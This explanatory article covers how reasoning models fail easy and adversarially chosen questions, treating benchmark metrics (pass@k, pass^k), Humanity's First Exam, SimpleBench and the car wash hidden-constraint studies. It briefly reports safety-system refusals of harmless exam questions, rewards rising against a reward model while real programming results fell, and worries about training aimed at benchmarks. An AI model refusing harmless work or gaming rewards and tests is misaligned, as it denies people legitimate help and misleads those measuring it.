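# How frontier reasoning models fail on edge cases and adversarially chosen questions, and how the failures are catalogued

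## What is a reasoning model, and what does an average score leave out?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate working before it answers. Most leading AI systems of 2026 are reasoning models, and their abilities are uneven. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, observe that models capable of computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow still fail at tasks that people consider routine. One much-repeated example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to wash the car.

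Researchers and ordinary users collect such failures, sort them by kind and check whether newer models repeat them. To understand their results, readers need some idea of what a reasoning model does before it answers and what a test score measures.

### Intermediate working

Unlike an ordinary language model, which begins its answer at once, a reasoning model first writes out its working, called a reasoning trace. In the trace it can split a problem into steps, try a method, abandon it and check a result. Many chat products hide the trace from the user. The word "reasoning" is a technical label here. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, the machine-learning author Raschka uses it to mean only that the model outputs such a trace, and warns against assuming that the model reasons as people do.

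OpenAI popularized the approach with its model o1 in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A model that has already learned to predict text receives a question with a known answer and writes 16 separate attempts at it. A program marks each attempt, either by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the model's code against a set of tests. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that attempts with marks above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards instead of from examples to copy. Apart from a small check on layout, the reward depended only on the final answer, not on the steps leading to it. In a version trained purely this way, the average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics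 competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the reasoning it wrote out grew longer as training went on.

The method needs questions whose answers a program can check, which in practice means mathematics, code and formal logic. For general requests, DeepSeek used reward models, separate networks that estimate which reply people would prefer. During prolonged training against these, the model's rewards rose while its programming results fell, so DeepSeek used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage. The training signal is therefore much more reliable for algebra than for everyday judgement.

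Reasoning models can also vary how much work they do on a question. DeepSeek-R1 used fewer than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) on "1+1=?" but averaged 8,793 on a set of 2024 competition problems, of which it solved 61.8%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, wrote 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7%. Newer models let the user set the level of effort. Microsoft's documentation page *ReasoningEffort type* lists six settings from "none" to "xhigh". Raschka describes one way to build such a control, in which developers put the effort label in the prompt during training and penalize each token more heavily when the label is "low".

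One product name can cover both a model that reasons at length and one that does not reason at all. According to Microsoft, GPT-5.1 does no reasoning unless the user changes the default setting. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its effort setting. More reasoning does not always improve the answer. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's competition scores rise steadily with reasoning time, but the tests in *ReasonBENCH* (2025) showed no statistically reliable difference in quality between effort settings, even though higher settings used more tokens. The gain seems to depend on the task and the model.

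### Benchmarks and runs

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. The usual score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. OpenAI reported that o1 solved an average of 11.1 of the 15 problems on a 2024 AIME exam, or 74%.

Averaging is necessary because a model can give different answers to the same question. A run is one independent attempt by a model at a prompt (papers also say "rollout" or "trial"). At each step of a run, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different token early in the reasoning can lead to a different answer.

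Users can often reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. Runs often differ even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces these differences to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and on a shared server that order depends on how many other requests the machine is processing. Occasionally this tiny difference changes which token the software picks. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, tested four models at temperature zero and found that two runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

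Much of this variation disappears in the average score. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes running each model three times on every benchmark, with almost 90% of the results varying by less than one point. That stability is more reassuring for someone ranking models than for someone with a single question to ask. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle-physics software, gave ten model set-ups the same tasks five times. The average score had a standard deviation of only about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet 49 of the 280 pairings of a set-up with a task switched between pass and fail at least once.

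### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Most published scores are pass@1, the average share of single runs that are correct. DeepSeek computed it from 4 to 64 runs per question, depending on the size of the test.

Pass@k is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of k runs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) adopted the measure from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues and introduced the method of estimating it that researchers now use. The paper's model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The measure has a practical meaning for programming because automatic tests can pick out the one working program among a hundred, whereas a person who asks for medical advice has no such tests for picking out a correct answer.

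Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all of k runs. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for work such as customer service, where an assistant has to get the same kind of request right every time.

Both can be estimated from a larger number of runs. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in c of n runs, and write C(n, k) for the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Then, for that question:

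- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), the proportion of such picks in which every run is correct;
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), one minus the proportion in which every run is wrong.

The benchmark's figure is the average over its questions. For a question with nine correct runs out of ten, pass@1 is 90%. With k = 2, there are 45 possible pairs of runs. Both runs are correct in 36 of them, so pass^2 is 80%, and at least one run is correct in all 45, so pass@2 is 100%.

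### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models each answer a benchmark of 100 questions ten times. Model A answers 95 questions correctly every time and misses the same five every time. Model B has a 5% chance of getting each question wrong on any given run, independently of the other runs. Each model would give about 50 wrong answers out of 1,000.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
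| pass@1 | 95% | 95% |
| pass@10 | 95% | almost exactly 100% |
| pass^10 | 95% | about 60% |

Model B's last figure is 0.95 to the tenth power, or 0.599. Over ten runs, it will answer about 40 of the 100 questions wrong at least once, but hardly any wrong every time.

Which model is better depends on the use. Asking Model B three times and taking the majority answer would raise its score from 95% to about 99%, but would not improve Model A's. However, a user who has found the five questions Model A gets wrong can avoid them, while Model B has no fixed set of questions to avoid. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) points out that consistency alone does not show quality. Scores on its project-management questions varied by at most 1.6 points between runs, but a model that consistent may still make the same mistake every time.

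Real models fall somewhere between A and B. On the retail tasks in Yao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs and in all eight runs on about 25% of tasks. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight runs on only about 2% of them, so it must have been much more dependable on some tasks than on others. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a pass@1 of 79.8% and a pass@64 of 90.0% for its model on the 2024 AIME. The model therefore failed a tenth of the problems in all 64 runs and solved the rest in roughly 89% of runs.

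The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Faghih and colleagues put each question to a model in several equivalent wordings and compared 118 pairs of models whose averages were within two points of each other. In 53% of the pairs, the model that did better when it had to answer only one of five wordings correctly did worse when it had to answer all five correctly. These were mostly smaller models answering without a reasoning trace, so the proportion may differ for the strongest systems, although the arithmetic behind the reversal applies to any model.

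Their results also show a weakness in pass^k, which researchers usually compute from repeated runs of one wording. When the model Qwen-3 8B answered the same question twice on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time if the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time if it changed. Because people phrase the same question in different ways, a pass^k from a single wording will tend to overstate how dependable a model is for them.

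### Unusual, hand-picked and difficult questions

None of these measures accounts for which questions are in the benchmark. Discussions of model failure often conflate three largely unrelated descriptions of a question.

An edge case is a valid but unusual input, at or beyond the margin of what a system was trained or tested on, and it can be very easy. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model on a million solutions of the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of new, randomly scrambled boards. It failed on a board one move away from the solution, and it assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%. Random scrambling almost never produces a nearly finished board, because only about one board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. This was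 a toy model with a single skill, so its failure does not establish why large reasoning models fail, but it does show that an input can be rare in training and still be easy for people.

An adversarially chosen question is one that somebody wrote or kept because some model fails it. Such a question need not be rare or hard. Kelly and colleagues, for instance, kept a starting question for their benchmark only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four runs. A failure rate on questions picked this way is not an estimate of the failure rate on questions in general.

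A question that is merely difficult requires knowledge or a lot of work. AIME problems are difficult, but they aren't unusual inputs for a model trained on mathematics, and they usually aren't chosen to defeat one. A question's difficulty for a model is also separate from its difficulty for a person, and can be measured by running the model on it several times. Chen and colleagues show three short programming problems that Codex had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of solving in a single run.

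Questions meant to trip up machines are older than language models. In a Winograd schema, changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" refers to the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The schemas are named after an example that the computer scientist Terry Winograd published in 1972. They once seemed a strong test of common sense, but in January 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* reported a score of 92.8% on a Chinese set of them.

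### Jaggedness

Jaggedness is uneven ability, where a model does hard tasks but fails ones that look easier. The image comes from a paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues about an experiment on office work with AI. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks AI does easily and tasks that seem about as difficult but are beyond its ability. It circulated as a working paper in September 2023 and, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), appeared in a journal in March 2026.

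In a post on 25 July 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the term "jagged intelligence" to describe how the best models of the time could solve complex mathematical problems and still "struggle with some very dumb problems". His example was a model that had just misjudged which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a note on the term's history, quotes the post. By April 2026, the term was in wide use among people who build AI and study its effects, according to The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026).

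The word "jagged" describes a pattern without explaining it, and the pattern depends on how we measure difficulty. The abilities of Bhatia's puzzle model are very jagged if we rank boards by how much effort they take a human, but fairly smooth if we rank them by how often each kind appeared in its training.

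## How often do the best models now fail easy questions, and is the rate falling?

When Google DeepMind tested 18 AI models in November 2026 on questions that people typically solve in a minute or two, the five best models failed about 2% to 4% of runs. The test included only questions that slightly older models sometimes failed, so the rate on ordinary easy questions is probably lower. Failure rates seem to be falling quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 12.8% of runs on the same questions, while its successor GPT-6.2 Sol failed 2.7%.

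These figures come from Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark that Kelly and colleagues released on 24 November 2026 through Kaggle, Google's website for machine-learning competitions. Its main score measures whether a model gets a question right every time, even when the details change slightly. A second benchmark, SimpleBench, has a much smaller human baseline, but its results go back to 2024.

### From viral mistakes to 544 questions

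The exam began with posts on X and Reddit in which users showed newly released models making elementary mistakes. Kelly and colleagues sorted these into five areas: logic, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, obeying constraints, and questions with a false premise. They then built a pilot set of 500 prompts from social media, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams. The five areas were too broad, because one prompt often needed several skills and a wrong answer didn't show which skill had failed. The team labelled the abilities each prompt required, grouped similar prompts, and settled on 23 narrow categories, including object counting, logical deduction, reordering strings of letters, and recognizing that an event never happened.

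The team wrote new questions for each category, since models might already have seen the viral ones. Each starting question, or seed, had to require a single skill and produce at least one error in 20 runs, four by each of five models. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the small, cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A question could therefore qualify even if only Flash-Lite failed it.

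Reviewers also tested for three qualities that make a failure go viral: simplicity (the task and the mistake are easy to explain), relatability (anyone could solve the task with common sense or ordinary perception), and shock value (a failure would look absurd in such a capable model). By June 2026, 321 seeds had passed.

The team then wrote four variants of each seed, changing the names, the order of clauses or the picture. Each variant had to test the same skill at the same difficulty, although the answer could change. In one family, the seed shows a sentence in coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter of every word. One variant asks for the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and another for every vowel in a phrase. Each variant also had to cause at least one error, this time on a panel of seven models. The team dropped six seeds for which it could not write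 enough such variants.

Four people who had not seen a seed before then tried to solve it. They could use pen and paper but no calculator, search engine or AI system. They answered 80.3% of the seeds correctly, with a median time of 1.5 minutes, and the team removed 64 families whose seed fewer than three of the four had solved. The remaining 251 families had passed as easy for people and hard for models, but the team then audited them and removed another 115, almost half, for flaws such as ambiguous wording, a wrong reference answer or a variant that changed the task. Collections of AI failures taken from social media without such an audit probably contain many faulty questions.

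After dropping the weakest or most redundant variant from each family, the team had 136 families of four, or 544 questions. Three of the 23 categories had no families left. About 58% of the questions include an image. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The team published 112 questions and kept the other 432 private.

### Sixteen correct answers out of sixteen

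Each model answered every question six times, without search or other tools. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the final answers with the reference answers.

The main score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times. Kelly and colleagues estimate it by computing pass^4 for each question from its six runs, using the formula given earlier, and multiplying the four results. A single error lowers the score sharply. If a model answers 23 of its 24 runs on a family correctly, the question with the error has a pass^4 of C(5, 4) / C(6, 4), or one third, and so does the whole family. A second error on the same question lowers both figures to one fifteenth.

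The most lenient score, family pass@4, gives a model credit for a family if at least one of the 16 answers is correct. The Family Reliability Gap is the team's name for the difference between the two scores.

The table gives results for ten of the 18 models, each at its highest tested effort setting. The last column shows what family pass^4 would be if every answer independently had the same chance of being correct.

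| Model | pass@1 | pass^4, single question | family pass^4 | family pass^4 if all answers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
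| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 81.7% | 56.8% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. With only 136 families, the margins of error are wide (about 4 points either way for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6 for most of the others near the top), so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain. All 18 models scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4, so the gap between the two scores depends almost entirely on family pass^4. The gap ran from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

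A few failed runs contained no wrong answer. About 3% of all failures were refusals by a provider's safety system, and another 2% were answers that ran past the length limit. Refusals occurred only with Anthropic's models. They made up 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's runs and lowered its family pass^4 by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the questions are harmless.

### Failures cluster on particular questions

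If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would have about an 89% chance (0.97^4) of answering all four questions in a family correctly once each, and about a 61% chance (0.97^16) of answering them all correctly four times each. The top five models averaged almost exactly 97% on single runs, and their average family pass^4 was 85.8%, much closer to 89% than to 61%.

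The errors must therefore cluster, and the two figures show that they do so mainly across repeated runs of the same question. A model's answers to a repeated question mostly agree, so three extra runs per question lower its score much less than they would if the runs were independent. Errors on similar questions, however, are almost independent. Kelly and colleagues compared the top 12 models' family scores with the scores expected if errors on the four questions in a family were independent, and the real scores were only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of these models made any error, it erred on just one question and answered the other three correctly in all six runs.

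Something about a particular picture or wording seems to make the best models fail, even though people regard the four questions in a family as equivalent. If the models simply lacked a skill, such as counting objects, they would fail all four questions that test it.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail because they lack the capability to answer. However, their main evidence is family pass@4, which counts a correct answer to one question as success on a family of four. Scores on single questions are lower. GPT-6.2 Astra failed about 73 of its 3,264 runs. Its single-question pass@4 was 97.9% and its pass^4 was 97.5%, so nearly all those failures must have come from about eleven questions that it got wrong every time. Astra is close to the imaginary Model A of the previous section, which always misses the same questions, and asking it again would rarely help. Gemini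 3.5 Flash-Lite, with a pass@4 of 83.6% and a pass^4 of 52.6%, is more like Model B, which misses different questions from run to run. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right.

Different companies' models also tend to fail the same question. At least two models failed in 122 of the families, and in 83 of those a single question accounted for half or more of the failed runs. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three questions produced 11 failures in total. Using one company's model to check another's is therefore a weaker safeguard than it may appear.

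A wrong answer key could also explain such a pattern. Kelly and colleagues report that the spatial family passed a manual check. They also had Claude Fable 5.2 review the failures, and it flagged only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct. But the four human solvers saw only the seeds, and no one measured how often people get the variants right. For a variant that nearly every model fails, the evidence that it is easy therefore rests on the reviewers' judgement.

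### Most of the remaining errors involve pictures

Mistakes in visual perception make up 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups are misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). In about 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. These shares are approximate because an AI model assigned the causes, though its labels matched a second model's in 84% of cases.

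The 73% is partly due to more than half of the exam's questions containing an image, but the models are also less reliable on those questions. The top nine scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, scored 83.3% on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 62.4% on vision. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest drop from text to images, at 8 points.

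More reasoning helps much less with images than with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's effort setting from low to high, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Averaged over the 18 models, extra effort added 28.5 points on tasks with strict constraints on the answer but only 1.9 on object counting. If a model misreads the picture at the start, a longer chain of reasoning still builds on the wrong facts.

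The benefit of more reasoning also varies widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% overall at low effort and 67.6% at maximum effort. Gemini 4 Neon used about twelve times as many reasoning tokens at its higher setting and scored one point lower, a difference well within the margin of error. The first stretch of reasoning seems to help most. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning, 36.6% at low effort (about 1,000 tokens per question) and 44.7% at high effort (about 3,500).

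People find nearly the opposite categories difficult. On the original 315 seeds, they did best on vision (84% correct) and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%). On the seeds in the final exam, the models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks. Across the 19 categories with enough questions to compare, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 means exactly reversed orders. Among individual categories, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

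People also got some seemingly easy questions wrong. When four people were asked about a historical event that never happened, three named a real treaty. Three of four left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. Even on the final seeds, which the team kept because at least three of four people solved them, human accuracy was 90.8%. Twelve of the 18 models had a higher pass@1 than that, although on the full set of questions, not just the seeds. A person who made independent errors at the same rate would get all 16 answers right only about 21% of the time. Nobody has tested people in this way, and their errors may well cluster too. Still, a family pass^4 below 100% doesn't by itself show that a model is less dependable than a person working without tools.

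### Newer models fail less, with exceptions

Kelly and colleagues also ran the exam on 11 older models. A simple comparison of old and new models would exaggerate the progress, because the team chose questions that models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed. The pairs below therefore exclude every model used to select the questions.

| Older model | Newer model | pass@1 | family pass^4 |
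|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Sol | 87.2% → 97.3% | 54.2% → 86.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra | 81.6% → 94.7% | 39.0% → 76.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | 75.9% → 74.8% | 28.6% → 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.3% → 91.2% | 47.3% → 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 66.6% → 91.7% | 32.9% → 67.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 85.7% → 93.4% | 49.7% → 73.7% |
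| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77.3% → 87.1% | 31.7% → 56.8% |

The newer model did much better than the older one in six of the seven pairs. The exception is Luna, OpenAI's smallest line in the comparison, where the newer model did no better.

Some bias probably remains. GPT-5.6 Sol may share weaknesses with its predecessor GPT-5.5, which was on the panel, and if so, the selection lowered Sol's score too. The comparison between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 is less exposed to this bias because Anthropic released both after the team had finished collecting questions. Fable's family pass^4 on vision rose from 30.5% to 62.4% between the two versions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, also released after the selection, scored 73.9% and 90.2% on vision. So even vision, the area with the most errors, is improving, although extra reasoning while answering does little to help.

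### SimpleBench since 2024

Humanity's First Exam is too new to show a longer trend, but SimpleBench has tested models since the first reasoning models appeared. Its multiple-choice text questions cover space and time, social situations and deliberately misleading wording, and are meant for people with no more than a high-school education. The test has 213 questions with six options each, and the score is the average of five runs, according to *SimpleBench*, a description by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Random guessing would score about 17%. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored 10.7%, so the wrong options evidently misled it.

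| Model | Released | SimpleBench score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | August 2025 | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.1 (high effort) | November 2025 | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 45.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |

Most of these scores come from SimpleBench's leaderboard. The figure for GPT-5.2 is from the news site Aigazine. Doroshenko, who follows AI leaderboards in a newsletter, recorded Claude Fable 5 taking first place from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had 79.6%. The top score is from *SimpleBench* (2026), a copy of the 8 September 2026 leaderboard published by the browser company Tabbit. GPT-6 Astra Pro was a tenth of a point behind, at 86.5%. Tabbit later could not recheck its source, so the top score and GPT-6 Astra Pro's are less certain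 than the others.

The human baseline on SimpleBench is 83.7%. The benchmark's page is headlined "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models". The version that lists Claude Fable as the top model, at 81.9%, adds that people outperformed every model tested, but the scores from September 2026 contradict that.

The results give little statistical support for ranking either people or the best models ahead. The human baseline comes from nine people who, according to Tabbit, answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, and more if the nine differed much in ability. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.8 points below the baseline and Fable 5.1 scored 2.9 points above it, both within that margin. The best models now do about as well as this small group, a large improvement on o1-preview's 41.7%.

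The standard prompt may also help the models. It includes instructions to think step by step and "always pick the most realistic answer", which is in effect a hint that the obvious calculation may be wrong. People who ask a chatbot a trick question rarely include such a hint.

Progress has not been steady. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 points below GPT-5 at the same effort setting, though that is only seven or eight questions out of 213 and may be chance. GPT-5.2 scored 10.9 points below GPT-5 and 15.8 below GPT-5 Pro. Those gaps are harder to attribute to chance, although Aigazine does not give GPT-5.2's effort setting and GPT-5 Pro is a more expensive kind of model. A new version can evidently be better at mathematics or programming but no better, or even worse, at this sort of question, so users who rely on a model for a particular task have reason to test it again after an upgrade.

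### Three explanations for rising scores

The most welcome explanation is that models have become better at reasoning. They may take account of more details in a question, represent the situation it describes and reject the obvious answer when it is impossible. If so, they should also do better on kinds of easy questions that no one has tested before.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, would raise the score without any such improvement. The model could recall the answer to a famous puzzle and still fail a new one of the same type. The risk grows as a benchmark ages, because people quote its questions in articles, videos and forum posts that later become training data.

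A developer can also train a model for this kind of test without seeing the private questions. SimpleBench publishes sample questions, and a developer could write thousands of similar ones and reward the model for correct answers. Multiple-choice trick questions suit the training method described in the previous section because a program can mark them. This differs from contamination because the model acquires a skill, but that skill may be narrower than the score implies and consist largely of recognizing that a question is a trick.

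SimpleBench's scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and all three may have contributed. The low scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 suggest that OpenAI was not training heavily for the benchmark in late 2025, but they aren't evidence about other companies or later models.

Humanity's First Exam provides better evidence against contamination. Its questions were new, and Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting them before 16 of the 18 main models came out. Those models can hardly have learned the answers from the internet. Targeted training is harder to rule out, because the exam's categories come from mistakes that went viral, and every AI company can see those posts and train on similar questions.

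The 112 published questions in Humanity's First Exam rank models almost exactly as the full set does, with a rank correlation of 0.97. If future models improve much more on these than on the 432 private questions, the likely reason would be contamination or training on the published examples. Other tests are also using more private questions to guard against this. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, gave private test sets more weight in its overall index "to prevent gaming". Google launched its exam with a three-week public contest to collect new questions, offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

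The best models still fail some other kinds of easy question. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a test of everyday visual judgement that the AI company built with Scale AI and announced in October. One question shows a library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the gaps between the other books, but Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each got this wrong in all three attempts. In another, a crew is preparing an aircraft whose access panels are open, but all three models identified the crew as visitors. Elorian chose these examples for display, so they don't provide a failure rate. But they show that GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on Humanity's First Exam, where it was right in 96.8% of its runs, does not extend to every question that people find easy.

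## Why do models overlook a condition that a question leaves unstated?

A hidden constraint is a condition that a question does not state but that decides the right answer. The best-supported explanation for why models overlook one is that they treat it as one consideration among several, so a more conspicuous detail that points to a familiar answer can outweigh it. The strongest models tested in July 2026 rarely missed hidden constraints, but they quite often acted on constraints that did not apply.

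### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that all four, ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity, recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

Opper, a company that sells access to AI models from many developers, then tried the question on 53 models, as Wunderlich describes in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 models chose to drive. When Opper asked each model ten times, 20% of the 530 answers were correct. Five models were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right some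 of the time, and 33 were never right.

Most of the wrong answers gave the same reason, that 50 metres is a short walk and walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need the car there for an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Perplexity's Sonar answered correctly on the single run, but only because it calculated that producing the food that fuels the walk pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs it made the same argument and chose walking every time.

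Opper also had Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, give the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. Seven models did better and 46 did worse. (Wunderlich's article puts the second number at 48, which doesn't match its own list of scores.) Each person answered only once, so nobody knows how many of the other 28.5% misunderstood the question and how many answered without reading it properly.

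The article later promotes Opper's tools for giving models more context, so the company had a commercial reason to emphasize the failures. However, it published the data from every run.

### Why a right answer can mislead

A model might recommend driving to the car wash because the car has to be there, or because it tends to recommend driving whatever the errand. We can tell which by asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card. If the model recommended driving because the car had to be there, it would switch to walking. Otherwise, it would still recommend driving.

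In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a series of experiments on this comparison. They wrote each scenario in two versions, one with a hidden constraint and one in which a small change removes it. In one scenario, the object to be moved is a couch, which is too heavy to carry. Replacing "couch" with "lamp" removes the constraint, and the people who rated the scenario then preferred the easier option.

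The main measure is selectivity, S = pA − pR, where pA is the probability that a model picks the cautious option (the one the constraint would require) when the constraint applies, and pR is the probability that it picks the same option when the constraint is removed. If a model answers each version seven times and picks the cautious option all seven times for the couch but only once for the lamp, pA is 1, pR is 1/7 and S is about 0.86. If it picks the cautious option every time for both, pA and pR are both 1 and S is zero, even though the model always gets the couch question right.

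An ordinary test contains only the first version of each question and reports pA as the model's accuracy. Accuracy over both versions is (1 + S)/2, which is lower than pA whenever a model applies constraints needlessly more often than it misses them. Li and colleagues call applying a constraint needlessly over-activation, and its rate is pR.

### How distance affects the answer

Li and colleagues tested how much the constraint affects models' answers by varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They used seven models that anyone can download, which let them read the exact probabilities each model gave to "walk" and "drive". For comparison, they also asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where the sensible answer does depend on the distance.

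The distance to the car wash made a large difference to the answers of all seven models, though it would have made none if they had treated the presence of the car as a requirement. The preference for walking faded with distance much as it did for the coffee shop, and the need to bring the car only lowered that preference by a roughly constant amount. With the coffee shop 10 metres away, Qwen3-32B gave "walk" about 4,400 times the probability of "drive". With the car wash at the same distance, "walk" was still about 130 times as probable. Among the distances tested, the model first preferred driving at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and at 2 kilometres for the car wash.

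Six of the seven models preferred walking at 100 metres in all six wordings of the question. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance, but its curve had the same shape as the others. It had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest effect from the constraint was enough to make it prefer driving.

Li and colleagues emphasize the correlation between the car wash and coffee shop curves, which was at least 0.80 for every model and in two similar scenarios about a petrol station and a tyre shop. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two curves that fall with distance will correlate to some extent. The fall in the car wash curve is itself stronger evidence.

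The same kind of weighing can also produce correct answers. When Li and colleagues varied how far someone had to take a large purchase home, four of six models chose the feasible option at every distance. The curves again resembled those for a trip without the constraint, but the constraint counted for more in this scenario.

Li and colleagues measured the probabilities of the two answers before the model had written any working, so their experiment shows only its initial leaning. This is a large limitation for reasoning models, because the working that follows may correct that leaning or make it worse. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that passed under these conditions, chose to drive in only one of ten runs when Wunderlich also asked it for a reason.

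### Five kinds of hidden constraint

Li and colleagues then wrote a set of 500 prompts, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), to see how widely the problem occurs. They tested 14 models with ten runs per prompt. In 142 of the prompts a hidden constraint applies. The constraints are of five kinds:

| Kind of constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object has to be at the destination | the car at the car wash | 61.5% |
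| Procedure: a step or time window is not met | the shop is closed | 81.7% |
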